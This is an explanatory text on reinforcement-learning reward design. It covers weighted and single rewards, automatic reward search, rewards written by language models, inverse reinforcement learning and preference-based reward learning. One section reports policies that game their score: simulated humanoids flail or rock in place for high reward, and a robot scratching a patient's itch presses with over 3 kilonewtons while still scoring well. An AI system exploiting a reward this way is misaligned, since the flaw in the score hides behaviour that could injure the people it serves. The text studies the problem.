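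The two sides are closer than the titles suggest, since a utility function also produces a single number. They differ over when to combine the goals. An agent that receives only a total can't distinguish a step that was bad for food from one that was bad for safety. If the designer changes the weights, that agent has to learn again from new totals, while an agent that keeps the parts separate can reuse what it has learned about each.

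A single reward can still work when a weighted sum fails. If the designer cares about the quality of each individual life, they can give the bunny no reward until the end of its life, then a reward equal to its food times its safety. Foraging then scores 16 and the other policies score 0. To learn efficiently from this reward, the bunny has to keep track of its food and safety totals.

The information available to the reward function turns out to be crucial. Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that for some tasks, no reward based only on the present state and action will do. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a bunny passes two forks in a path each day and should turn the same way at both, no matter which. Let left and right be worth a and b at the first fork, and c and d at the second. Then

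(a + c) + (b + d) = (a + d) + (b + c)

The left side adds up the values of the two good policies, left-left and right-right, and the right side adds up the values of the two bad ones. Since the sums are equal, the good policies can't both be better than both of the bad ones. If the state at the second fork includes which way the bunny turned at the first, the designer can avoid this problem by rewarding the bunny when the two turns match.

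Bowling and colleagues (2023) worked out when a single reward is enough. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) lists the five axioms that the designer's preferences must satisfy. Four come from expected utility theory. The designer must be able to compare any two prospects, and the comparisons must not run in a circle. A small enough chance of something terrible must be acceptable for a sufficient gain. If one prospect is better than another, it must stay better when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. The fifth axiom requires the designer to discount delayed outcomes consistently.

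Several of the alternatives above violate one of these conditions. Strict priority for safety violates the condition on small chances, because no amount of food justifies even the smallest risk. Judging the bunny by the utility of its average returns violates the condition on mixtures, because the coin toss is worth 25 while feasting and hiding are both worth 0. With a single reward, a coin toss between two policies is worth the average of the two and can never be better than both. The requirement that 88 per cent of trips succeed violates the same condition in Space Traders, where a mixture of two policies beats either one alone. Hamidi and Deacon also mention goals that people can't compare at all, which violate the first condition.

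A defender of single rewards could reply that some of these preferences are mistakes or simplifications. Someone who claims that safety always comes first but still drives across town for bread doesn't hold a strict priority. In the coin toss case, if the owner cares about the total output of a hundred robots, the designer can treat the fleet as one agent and reward it once, for the product of its total food and total safety. The preference then fits the axioms, but the agent's state has to describe a hundred robots, which makes learning much harder. Goals that really can't be compared are more difficult to handle, because any single reward will rank them anyway.

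Hamidi and Deacon draw an alternative from evolution. Organisms evolved flight, vision and hearing even though natural selection had no separate target for any of them. Animals only had to survive long enough to reproduce. They suggest that learning algorithms could use a similar minimal criterion while generating many varied candidates. Because this method discards the candidates that fail, it suits a simulation with thousands of bunnies better than one robot in a house.

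## Searching for a reward automatically

A designer who can simulate thousands of bunnies can also try thousands of reward functions and discard the bad ones. A program can do this search, so the designer doesn't have to adjust the numbers by hand.

### Two loops

An automatic reward search has an outer loop and an inner loop. The outer loop proposes a reward function. The inner loop trains a new agent in the usual way, using only that reward, and then scores the agent by the task metric. The outer loop then either picks the reward function whose agent scored best or uses the scores to decide what to propose next.

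Suppose a bunny lives for at most 1,000 steps, and the task metric is the number of meals it eats. It can graze safely beside its burrow, where it gets a meal on one step in five. Or it can feed in the open field, where each step has a 1 per cent chance that the wolf kills it and otherwise brings a meal. The bunny eats about 200 meals on average if it stays by the burrow, but only about 99 if it feeds in the field.

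The designer sets the reward for a meal to 1 and lets the search choose a penalty k for dying. With γ = 0.9, grazing is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. The value V of feeding in the field satisfies

V = 0.99(1 + 0.9V) − 0.01k, which gives V = (0.99 − 0.01k)/0.109

| Penalty k | Value of the field | Value of the burrow | Where the bunny feeds | Meals in its life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.08 | 2 | Field | 99 |
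| 25 | 6.79 | 2 | Field | 99 |
| 50 | 4.50 | 2 | Field | 99 |
| 75 | 2.20 | 2 | Field | 99 |
| 100 | −0.09 | 2 | Burrow | **200** |

Of these five candidates, the search picks the penalty of 100, though any penalty above about 77 would work equally well. The task metric has no penalty for death, but the reward function needs one because an agent with γ = 0.9 gives little weight to the meals it would lose by dying young. With γ = 0.999, grazing would be worth 200 and the field about 90, so the bunny would stay by the burrow even without a penalty.

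### The optimal reward

Singh and colleagues called the winner of such a search the *optimal reward function* and defined it as

r* = argmax E[F(h)], over all r in R

R is the set of candidate reward functions. The history h is everything that happens to an agent over its life while it learns from r, and F is the fitness, or task metric. E averages over chance events and the different environments the agent might face. Because F is calculated from the whole history, an agent that nearly starved while learning but behaves perfectly at the end can score lower than one that learned a decent routine quickly.

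Under this definition, the optimal reward depends on the agent. The penalty of 100 suits the bunny with γ = 0.9 but is unnecessary for the more patient one. A reward found with one learning algorithm also may not work with another.

The reward that the search picks also depends on which candidates it tries. F can be any function of a life, so the designer could set it to food times safety, the product that favoured the foraging bunny in the previous section. But if the candidates are only weighted sums of food and safety, each will produce a bunny that either feasts or hides, and both score 0. To produce the forager, the search would need candidates of a different form, such as rewards that depend on how much food and safety the bunny has had so far.

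If the candidate rewards include the plain task metric, the optimal reward can't do worse than that metric. Experiments are needed to measure how much better it can do.

### A thirst penalty of 0.04

Singh and colleagues ran their first search in the hungry-thirsty world, where only steps without hunger count towards fitness but a thirsty agent can't eat. Each candidate reward function assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. They tried 3,240 candidates with lifetimes of 75,000 steps, so even one life per candidate would have taken 243 million steps. They averaged each candidate's fitness over many lives with food and water in different corners. They repeated this with several learning rates and amounts of exploration and used each candidate's best result, so that a good reward function wouldn't lose because of unsuitable settings.

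These were the winning values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Under the winning reward function, a hungry agent loses 0.04 more per step when it is also thirsty. This thirst penalty is the difference that matters, although water has no fitness value of its own. Every candidate that beat the best reward function that ignored thirst had a positive thirst penalty. Only a narrow range of penalties beat it, and 0.04 did best. Some candidates kept the agent free of thirst for far more of its life than the winner did, but the agent ate less.

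The bottom row of the table gives a well-fed agent twice as much reward when it is thirsty as when it isn't, but this probably means nothing. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst then returns with a probability of 0.1 whatever it does. A meal therefore brings an average reward of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.55, and the agent can't influence which of the two values it gets. An automatic search can leave such a difference in place because it has little effect on behaviour.

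The simplest reward function, with a positive number for not being hungry and 0 otherwise, did very badly. Singh and colleagues suspect that it explored too little. The agents started with value estimates very close to 0 for every action. If a hungry step gives a reward of −0.05 and the learning rate is 0.5, trying an action once lowers its value to about −0.025, so the agent next tries actions it hasn't tried yet, which still have values near 0. If the reward is 0 instead, the value of the tried action also stays near 0, and the agent has no reason to switch to untried ones.

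With unlimited time and a suitable learning algorithm, an agent would learn the best policy from the simple reward alone. Singh, Lewis and colleagues make this point about a similar experiment in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. The thirst penalty helps an agent that has only one life to discover that drinking leads to food.

### Boxes and worms

The same two papers describe a world with two boxes in place of the food and water. A closed box contains food, but the agent has to open it and eat on the next step, before the food escapes. An open box closes again with a probability of 0.1 per step. In one version, the boxes are empty for the first 10,000 steps, so the agent can't gain any fitness until the second half of its life.

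Out of 54,000 candidates, the winning reward for this version gave −0.01 when the agent was hungry and a box was half open, and −0.05 in every other hungry state. Opening a box therefore reduced the penalty for being hungry. The agent learned to run between the boxes and open them while they were still empty, so it could eat as soon as food appeared. An agent whose reward depended only on eating couldn't start learning until then. It usually stayed beside one box and waited for it to close, which took ten steps on average, although walking to the other box was quicker.

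A potential-based hint, which leaves the best policy unchanged, might not have been enough here. Singh and colleagues note that agents eventually unlearn such hints, so one that encouraged box-opening would have had to last through 10,000 steps without food. The winning reward for half-open boxes was permanent. It also had to stay small, because under some candidate rewards agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but neglected to eat.

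In the next experiment, the reward differs more sharply from the task metric. A bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors on a 3×3 grid. There is one worm at a time, at the end of a corridor. After the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can't see a worm until it stands on the same square. It plans its moves with a learned model of the world, but the model keeps predicting food where the bird has found food before.

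Each candidate reward has the form

r = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so the search could keep the pair at a fixed length and vary its direction.

| Reward function | β₁, for eating | β₂, for novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
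|---|---|---|---|
| The task metric | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Winner of the search | 0.147 | 0.989 | **408.7** |

Rewarding the bird only for worms, which were all the designers counted, was worse than not rewarding it at all, because the bird got stuck waiting for food that wasn't coming. Under the winning reward, an action that the bird hasn't taken for ten steps earns 0.989 × 0.9 = 0.89, about six times the extra reward for a worm. The weight on novelty makes up for a bad model, so the weights don't show how much the designers valued variety relative to worms.

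### Evolving the numbers

Trying every candidate becomes impractical as the reward function gains more numbers. If each number can take ten values, a function with four numbers has 10,000 versions and one with ten numbers has ten billion. An evolutionary search, such as the genetic algorithm that Humphrys used for the house robot, tests only a fraction of them.

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in the hungry-thirsty world. The candidates were small programs that computed a reward from the agent's state. Given only hunger and thirst, the search found a better reward function than the exhaustive search had, partly because it wasn't restricted to a fixed list of values. Adding the agent's position led to a slightly better one. Adding two or four variables that held random numbers slowed the search relatively little. These were early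 results in a very small world, but they suggest that a designer might not have to know in advance which variables belong in the reward.

*Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes an older method that evolved more than the reward. Each agent had two neural networks, one for choosing actions and one for evaluating situations, and evolution set the starting weights of both. Singh and colleagues point out that this evolves something closer to a value than to a reward. With an evolved reward, the bunny would be born disliking meeting the wolf and would have to learn to keep away from it, whereas with an evolved value it would be born with a sense that squares near the wolf are bad.

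The evolved rewards in Humphrys's Ant World show most clearly how a task metric sets a trade-off between food and danger. This is the ant-like creature from earlier, whose food, nest and predator modules compete through W-learning. The predator module gets its reward for losing sight of a predator. The search had to find the sizes of all three modules' rewards. Each creature learned for 1,800 runs of 50 steps and then went through 200 test runs, which gave it a fitness of

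fitness = C_F × (food brought to the nest) − C_P × (encounters with a predator)

with both quantities averaged per run. About 15 generations of about 60 creatures were enough, or some 90 million steps in all. The search was repeated with different values of C_P, and produced these winners for C_F = 1:

| Cost of an encounter, in pieces of food | Reward for food | Reward for the nest | Reward for escaping | Predator module's share of states | Food per run | Encounters per run |
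|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 15.75% | 3.65 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 0.19 | 1.23 | 49.01% | 2.99 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 1.80 | 63% | 2.61 | 0 |

From the first row to the second, the rewards for food and the nest hardly change, but the reward for escaping becomes seven times as large. The predator module then controls about half of the possible states instead of a sixth. Humphrys warns that this share is only a rough measure of influence, because a few important states can matter more than many rarely visited ones. The last two columns are better evidence, and they show that the second creature brings home 18 per cent less food and meets a predator 27 times less often.

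The evolved rewards don't match the metric's exchange rate between food and encounters. In the second row, an encounter cancels out ten pieces of food, yet the reward for escaping is still smaller than the reward for finding food. The rewards only have to make the predator module strong enough to override the others when a predator is close. They also contain a loophole, since a creature could keep collecting the reward for escaping by repeatedly seeking out predators and getting away. However, the predator module can sense predators only at short range, and the fitness function would have penalized the encounters.

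Hand-written programs were still competitive. When the penalty for an encounter was one piece of food, the best evolved creature scored 3.24 and the best of four programs 3.23. At a penalty of ten, a program that always fled from visible predators scored higher, 2.93 to 2.84, and at a penalty of a hundred, the evolved creature scored higher, 2.61 to 2.39. But the programmer had to think of a new rule each time the penalty increased, while the search needed only a new value of C_P.

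### Reward functions written by language models

The searches so far varied numbers or assembled small programs at random. A language model can propose reward functions that already make some sense, since it can read a description of the task and knows how programmers usually write rewards. *Eureka*, which Ma and colleagues published in 2024, uses a language model as the outer loop. As *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes it, one round goes like this:

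1. The model reads the task description and the source code of the simulated environment, and writes a batch of reward functions as code.
2. A standard learning algorithm trains one policy on each of them.
3. The program scores every policy by the task metric and keeps the reward function behind the best one.
4. The model receives a summary of how each term of that reward function changed during training, and writes a new batch based on it.

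In one run, the model wrote eight reward functions from the same description of a task, which was to make a robot arm press a button. Each reward function was used to train a policy for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89 per cent of attempts, and the worst never did. The model then received feedback on the separate reward terms for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred on it, including where the policy fell short.

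Many variants followed, and each paper tested its method differently. The October 2026 comparison ran Eureka and four other methods on the same 21 simulated robot tasks, and a sixth method on 15 of them. Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards. Most searches had five rounds of eight reward functions, or 40 training runs. REvolve, which keeps several separate populations of reward functions instead of one current best, performed best overall. The differences between the other methods were mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

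The researchers then tested 30 design choices by adding them one at a time to existing methods. Only four clearly helped:

- judging each reward function by the policy from the point in training where it earned the most of its own reward
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking candidates by whether they completed the task
- showing the model the last four turns of its work

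Most of the other ideas made little difference, including several of the researchers' own. Two new methods that combined a few simple choices came first and second, even on tasks the researchers hadn't used to choose them.

Further rounds brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attributed to the model mainly tuning coefficients. They also measured how far each round's best reward function was from the one supplied with the environment, using a distance that ignores potential-based hints. Over five rounds, the best function came significantly closer in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task and moved further away in 10. On the whole, being closer didn't predict a better score. Like the bird's reward for novelty, these rewards could work well without resembling the measure of success.

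With a fixed budget of 16 reward functions, writing them all at once did about as well on seven of ten tasks as using feedback to revise them over several rounds. Some of the benefit of these methods may therefore come from testing many candidates, though revision did help on the three harder tasks.

### High scores and a painful scratch

A search selects whatever scores well, including behaviour that nobody wanted. Two of the researchers watched 257 video clips of trained policies and rated whether each robot had completed its task and whether it had done so naturally. The ratings are a rough guide, because there were only two raters and both worked on the project, but some of the failures were hard to dispute.

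In the tasks where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 policies earned more than three quarters of the reward that counts as success. The raters found all nine unnatural, and the robots typically flailed their limbs. To check whether faulty training was the cause, the researchers also wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward, so the fault lay in the score.

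In a task where a robot arm scratches a patient's itch, one policy at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy still scored well, even though the score included terms for contact force as well as distance, speed and effort.

In these robot tasks, the methods that used a score to choose between candidates used the reward function supplied with the environment. That function was also written by hand, with its own weighting of force, distance and effort. The outer loop would have selected candidates by that weighting even if a language model had written flawless reward code.

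The comparison also included a method that ranks policies without any score, by showing pictures from each run to a model that rates how well the robot did. This avoids the risk of a badly written formula, but the pictures don't show how hard a robot is pressing. The model was also least reliable for the best policies, where its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost double the usual difference.

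### Writing the task metric instead

When designers search for a reward automatically, they still have to set the trade-off between food and danger, but they set it in the task metric instead of the reward. The search chose the ant's reward for escaping a predator, but someone had to decide how many pieces of food each predator encounter should cancel out in the metric.

This question is often easier because the task metric only has to rank finished agents. It can be sparse, arrive at the end of a life, or use information that the agent never sees. A count of worms worked well for choosing between birds, even though it was useless for teaching the bird. The designer's job is simplest when there is one such count and every other goal matters only because it helps raise that count. The search can then find how much to reward water, exploration or caution to help the agent learn.

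When the metric itself contains several goals, a roughly correct exchange rate between them may still be enough. Among the three Ant World creatures, the second scores higher than the first once avoiding an encounter is worth more than (3.65 − 2.99)/(0.41 − 0.015) = 1.7 pieces of food, and the third scores higher than the second above about 26. A designer unsure whether to use 5 or 20 would therefore choose the second creature either way. A longer search would probably find creatures between these three and make the choice more sensitive to the exact rate. The designer can also look at the results directly and judge whether avoiding 0.395 encounters per run is worth losing 0.66 pieces of food, which is easier than judging whether escaping should earn 0.17 or 1.23.

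The metric is harder to write when success includes qualities that are hard to measure, such as a natural gait or a gentle touch. Omitting something from the metric also matters more than omitting it from a single handwritten reward, because the search tests many candidate rewards and keeps any that score higher because of the omission.

Rare accidents pose a similar problem. The second creature in the table met a predator three times in its 200 test runs, and the third never did. If each encounter counts as a loss of a hundred pieces of food, those three lowered the second creature's average by 1.5 pieces per run, which was enough to decide which creature won. But a creature that meets a predator in 1.5 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 200 runs without an encounter. A search that tests hundreds of creatures will sometimes pick one that was just lucky, so the winner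 needs a new, much longer test before anyone relies on its record.

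## Learning the trade-off from people

Many people can recognise a sensible exchange rate between food and danger but can't put a number on it, even in a task metric. They can still do the task themselves, choose between two ways of doing it, or write down a rough reward. A program can work backwards from any of these to the rewards that would explain what the person did.

### Watching what someone does

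Inverse reinforcement learning, which works from demonstrations, usually relies on the assumption that people tend to choose actions with high value but sometimes make mistakes:

P(a|s) = exp(ηQ(s,a)) / [exp(ηQ(s,a)) + exp(ηQ(s,b)) + …]

The sum in the denominator covers every available action. The number η measures how reliably the person picks the best one. If η is 0, the person chooses at random, and if η is very large, the person almost always picks the best action.

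Suppose a person steers the bunny, and the values of its three possible moves are these, as in the earlier example with the Arbi-Q arbitrator:

| | Food | Safety from the wolf | Best move if food has a weight of |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.8 | −0.5 | more than 11/12 |
| North | 0.7 | 0.6 | between 1/7 and 11/12 |
| West | 0.1 | 0.7 | less than 1/7 |

The two weights add up to 1. We learn little about them if the person goes north, because north is good for both goals, but going east is much stronger evidence. With η = 10, a step east has a probability of about 60 per cent if food has a weight of 0.95, but only 0.6 per cent if the weights are equal. Multiplying the probabilities of many steps shows which weights best fit the whole demonstration.

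Rothkopf and Ballard (2013), in *Modular inverse reinforcement learning for visuomotor behavior*, used this approach for walking. They calculated the values for each goal once, with a reward of 1, so they only had to find the weights. The weights had to add up to 1 because doubling all of them and halving η would leave every probability the same.

The method was tested on a simulated walker with known weights, which walked along a pavement collecting targets and avoiding obstacles. Across a hundred runs for each combination of weights, the typical error was below 0.15 for almost all combinations. The estimates were clearly off when there were fewer than about 20 targets or obstacles, because the walker then visited only a small part of the possible situations. A walker rewarded only for avoiding obstacles took very different routes from one run to the next, but the method could still recover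 its weights.

*Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* applied a refined version to 25 students who walked through a virtual room. The students followed a path, collected blue spheres (targets) and avoided red cubes (obstacles). When they had to do all three, the average estimated weights were 0.18 for targets, 0.42 for obstacles and 0.40 for the path. These were very close to the weights predicted from trials in which the same students followed the path while either collecting targets or avoiding obstacles, but not both.

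The model also estimated discount factors of 0.77 per step for targets and 0.68 per step for obstacles. With these averages, an obstacle right next to the walker matters more than twice as much as a target at the same distance, but at seven steps, or about 4 metres, they matter equally. The trade-off between targets and obstacles therefore depends on distance, even for an average student.

In the combined task, the full model's predictions of walking direction were off by about 28 degrees on average, compared with 51 degrees for a method without modules. But a version that gave every relevant goal a reward of the same size and estimated only the discount factors was off by 30 degrees, so estimating the weights added little accuracy on this measure. The students also had little at stake, since hitting a cube only set off a buzzer.

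### Different rewards for the same behaviour

Even unlimited demonstrations may fit several rewards, a problem called *non-identifiability*. A reward of 0 for everything makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits anything a person does. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a potential-based shaping reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless because the agent would behave the same way under any of the rewards. But rewards that lead to the same behavior in one environment may lead to different behavior in another. In the previous section, a bunny stayed by its burrow with either γ = 0.9 and a death penalty of 100, or γ = 0.999 and no penalty. An observer can't tell from this whether the bunny dislikes death itself or the loss of future meals. On the last step of its life, the bunny with the penalty would still stay by the burrow, while the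 one with γ = 0.999 would run into the field, where a meal is more likely.

### Choosing between a meal and a safe wait

An owner who can't demonstrate the task may still be able to choose between two options. Suppose the bunny can wait safely or run for a meal, with a probability p of dying on the way. Let a safe wait be worth 0, a meal 1 and a death −m, so that m is the number of meals a death is worth. Running has an average value of

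(1 − p) − pm

so an owner who answers consistently chooses the meal when m is below (1 − p)/p. Three answers already set limits on m:

| Risk of death | Owner's choice | Limit on m |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Wait | above 3 |
| 10% | Wait | above 9 |
| 2% | Meal | below 49 |

The answer at 25 per cent adds nothing once we know the one at 10 per cent. Together, the answers put m between 9 and 49, so the highest possible rate is 5.4 times the lowest. The next question could narrow this range by very different amounts:

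| Risk in the next question | Range if the owner chooses the meal | Range if the owner waits | Highest rate divided by lowest, in the worse case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | impossible | 9 to 49 | 5.4 |
| 6% | 9 to 15.7 | 15.7 to 49 | 3.1 |
| **1 in 22, or 4.5%** | 9 to 21 | 21 to 49 | **2.3** |
| 3% | 9 to 32.3 | 32.3 to 49 | 3.6 |

A risk of 1 in 22 is the best choice because it splits the range of 9 to 49 meals at 21, so either answer leaves a range whose top is about 2.3 times its bottom. A risk of 6 per cent, halfway between 2 and 10, could leave a larger ratio. After the 1 in 22 question, two more well-chosen questions would reduce the ratio to 1.5 and then 1.2. If the designer cares about the width of the range in meals rather than its ratio, the best question splits it at 29, which means a risk of 1 in 30.

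Real owners sometimes contradict themselves. The *Bradley-Terry model*, the usual model for comparisons, makes room for this:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−η[U(A) − U(B)]))

In this formula for demonstrations with only two actions, U is the total reward the person assigns to each option. With η = 5 and a risk of 1 in 22, an owner with m = 9 chooses the meal 94 per cent of the time, but an owner with m = 20 chooses it only 56 per cent of the time. The closer a question is to the owner's true rate, the more often the designer has to repeat it. Learning a reward means finding the numbers that make the recorded answers most probable. Developers of language models use the same method on a much larger scale.

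Most systems ask people to compare two recorded behaviours instead of telling them the risk. This can hide the trade-off, because a recording of a bunny that ran past the wolf and ate shows a meal and no death. Even a very cautious owner might prefer it to a recording of a bunny that waited. Some recordings have to show deaths to reveal how the owner weighs them against food. If the owner prefers a bunny that ate ten meals and survived over one that ate thirty and died, then avoiding a death is worth more than twenty meals to that owner.

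Choosing the questions carefully helps less in these systems than in the example with a single unknown number. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared selected questions with random ones on 12 simulated tasks. On most tasks, its method with selected questions matched or beat the other algorithms, but on two it did so badly that its average looked worse than with random questions. The main experiments used a program that always preferred the behaviour with the higher true reward, so they also left out the inconsistency of human answers.

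### When neither option is better

Sometimes the owner can't choose between two lives. In an earlier example, one bunny feasted in the open and scored 10 for food and 0 for safety, while another hid and scored 0 for food and 10 for safety. If both goals count equally, the Bradley-Terry model gives each life a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, the same as for two identical lives. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that designers often throw such comparisons away. They argue that an inability to choose is useful evidence that the goals conflict.

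Their model allows four answers. It starts with the difference between the two options on each goal and gives every answer a score:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| A is better | half the sum of the differences |
| B is better | minus half the sum of the differences |
| Equally good | a constant, say 1 |
| Can't compare | κ√d × the standard deviation of the differences, plus a constant, say 0 |

Here d is the number of goals and κ measures how sensitive the person is to conflict. The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. For feasting and hiding, the differences are 10 and −10. With κ = 0.5, "can't compare" scores 7.1 and has a probability of over 99 per cent. For two identical lives, "equally good" is the most likely answer.

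These answers still don't fully determine the reward for each goal. With two goals, they determine the sum of the rewards, but not which reward belongs to food and which to safety, or how strongly the two goals conflict. With three or more goals, infinitely many sets of rewards fit the answers. Suppose the goals are food, water and safety, and one life scores 3 higher than another on food and the same on water and safety. The differences (3, 0, 0) have the same sum and standard deviation as (−1, 2, 2), so the model predicts the same answers for both. A program could therefore fit every answer perfectly and still assign a lower food reward to the life with more food.

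The sum is enough for a designer who wants a single policy that counts the goals equally, in the units the program has learned, but not for one who wants to offer a choice of trade-offs. Asking people about one goal at a time, such as which of two lives was safer, would help, but their answers wouldn't show how much food the extra safety was worth.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer usually tests a reward in a few environments and keeps it if the agent behaves well there. The reward is therefore good evidence about what the designer wants in those environments and poor evidence about anything else. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned this observation into a method. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour in the test environment that is good by the designer's true standards. If w̃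 stands for the written weights and w for a candidate for the true ones, then

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(βw·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is how plausible w was beforehand. The agent works out how it would behave in the test environment under the written reward, and φ̃ lists the results, such as the average numbers of meals and deaths. The product w·φ̃ is the return of that behaviour if w is the true reward. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so that w doesn't become more probable just because it gives all behaviour a high return.

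Suppose a designer tests a bunny in a field where it can run for two meals, one with a 1 in 1,000 risk of death and the other with a 1 in 2 risk. The designer writes a reward in which a death counts as a loss of 20 meals, and the bunny takes only the safer meal. It would have done the same if a death counted as any loss between 1 and 999 meals. If all these values were equally plausible beforehand, the test gives the bunny no reason to think the right value is 20 rather than 500. The choice of value matters only when the bunny meets a risk such as 1 in 100, which it should accept if a death counts as 20 meals and refuse if it counts as 500.

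Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world where a robot had to reach a target quickly and preferably stay off the grass. The test map had only dirt and grass besides the target, but the robot then had to cross maps that were 5 per cent lava. A robot that took the written reward literally could drive straight through the lava. The other robot knew that any penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour on the original map, so it treated the penalty as unknown. It drew a sample of plausible rewards and chose the route whose return was highest under the worst of them:

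best route = argmax over routes of [min over sampled w of w·φ(route)]

The cautious robot usually avoided the lava, even when it received 50 raw measurements per square and had no category for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot had to use a weighted sum of the raw measurements to explain behaviour planned from the labels, which made it harder to work out how uncertain it should be.

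Planning for the worst case makes the bunny act as if a death were as bad as 999 meals are good, so it refuses every risk of death above 1 in 1,000. This doesn't reveal the missing exchange rate between meals and deaths. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The result also depends on where each reward puts its zero, which they had to set by comparing routes with a standard such as typical behaviour on the original map. They expected it would be better to use the uncertainty to ask the designer further questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on the same model of a designer who picks a reward from a set of options.

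### A separate reward for each environment

The researchers chose the written rewards in those experiments themselves, so the results don't show how well the method works with real designers. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, tested a related idea with people. A designer who tunes one reward for several environments often fixes the behaviour in one and spoils it in another. They let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and then combined the evidence:

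P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(w̃_N | w, M_N)

A designer may write a separate reward for each environment. Suppose a bunny should refuse a 10 per cent risk of death for a meal in one field and accept a 2 per cent risk in another. The designer might make a death count as much as 100 meals in the first field and 5 in the second. Each reward produces the right behaviour in its own field, although the two values look contradictory. Averaging them gives 52.5, which would make the bunny refuse the 2 per cent risk. Treating each reward as evidence of the behaviour the designer wants in that field gives a value between 9 and 49, which works in both.

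Ratner and colleagues recruited 30 people online for a study with a grid world and 60 for one with a simulated robot arm. The arm had to keep a suitable distance from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Participants set the weights with sliders, once for all the environments together and once for each separately. The researchers measured how long this took, how easy people found it, and the *regret*, or how far the robot's return in new environments fell short of the best possible.

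Across the two studies, designing the rewards separately took 51.4 per cent less time on average than designing one jointly, reduced regret by 69.8 per cent and raised the ease-of-use rating by 84.6 per cent. Treating the jointly designed reward as evidence too didn't remove the difference in regret, so at least part of the benefit came from dividing up the job.

Further experiments in the grid world covered a wider range of conditions, and the average improvements fell to 25.7 per cent for time and 43.6 per cent for regret. The method worked best when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. With only two, the joint task was easy, and with all five, every separate task was as complicated as the joint one. Designing rewards was quicker for environments in which many different rewards produced the right behaviour, but those environments provided less information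 about the true reward.

All participants saw the route the robot was supposed to take and adjusted the sliders until the robot took it. The studies therefore show that dividing up the work helps people express a trade-off that someone else has chosen. People who had to decide for themselves how close a robot arm should come to someone's head might find the task harder, and their separate answers might be inconsistent.

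### Mistaken beliefs about the danger

The methods above also assume that people know how the world works. Suppose an owner thinks a death is as bad as losing 20 meals and would therefore accept a risk of up to 1 in 21 for one meal. The wolf catches the bunny on 2 per cent of runs, but the owner believes the figure is 10 per cent and tells the bunny to wait. A program that interprets this instruction using the true risk will infer that the owner considers a death worse than losing 49 meals. If the bunny later faces a 3 per cent risk that the owner judges correctly, it may refuse a meal that the owner wants it to take.

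Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, ran a randomised experiment on such beliefs with 211 people, mostly students. Participants helped an elf called Elfie plan a route to a cookie without falling into holes. The researchers told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the edges, but gave everyone the same goal. Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so they couldn't learn how the ground really behaved.

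Participants gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and placing obstacles to make Elfie replan. In all three, people who believed the edges were dangerous favoured routes further from them. The researchers estimated that the instructions' effect through participants' stated beliefs about slipping was 0.59 standard deviations on maps that looked grassy and 0.33 on maps that looked icy. This difference could have been chance.

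The instructions also affected feedback in ways that the measured beliefs didn't explain, so some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. The experiment also didn't train an agent on the feedback, so it doesn't show how much worse a learned reward would be. But it suggests that replacing comparisons with corrections won't solve the problem. Asking owners how dangerous they think the wolf is would at least show whether they refuse out of caution or because they misjudge the danger.

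### Combining people who disagree

Programs often learn one reward from many people. According to the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the standard model assumes that they all have the same preferences. Suppose half of a group thinks dying is as bad as losing 10 meals and the other half thinks it is as bad as losing 40. If the program asks everyone whether to take a 1 in 21 risk of death for a meal, half choose the meal and half choose to wait. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these answers sets the value of a death at 20 meals and treats each person's answer as random, even though each would give the same answer every time.

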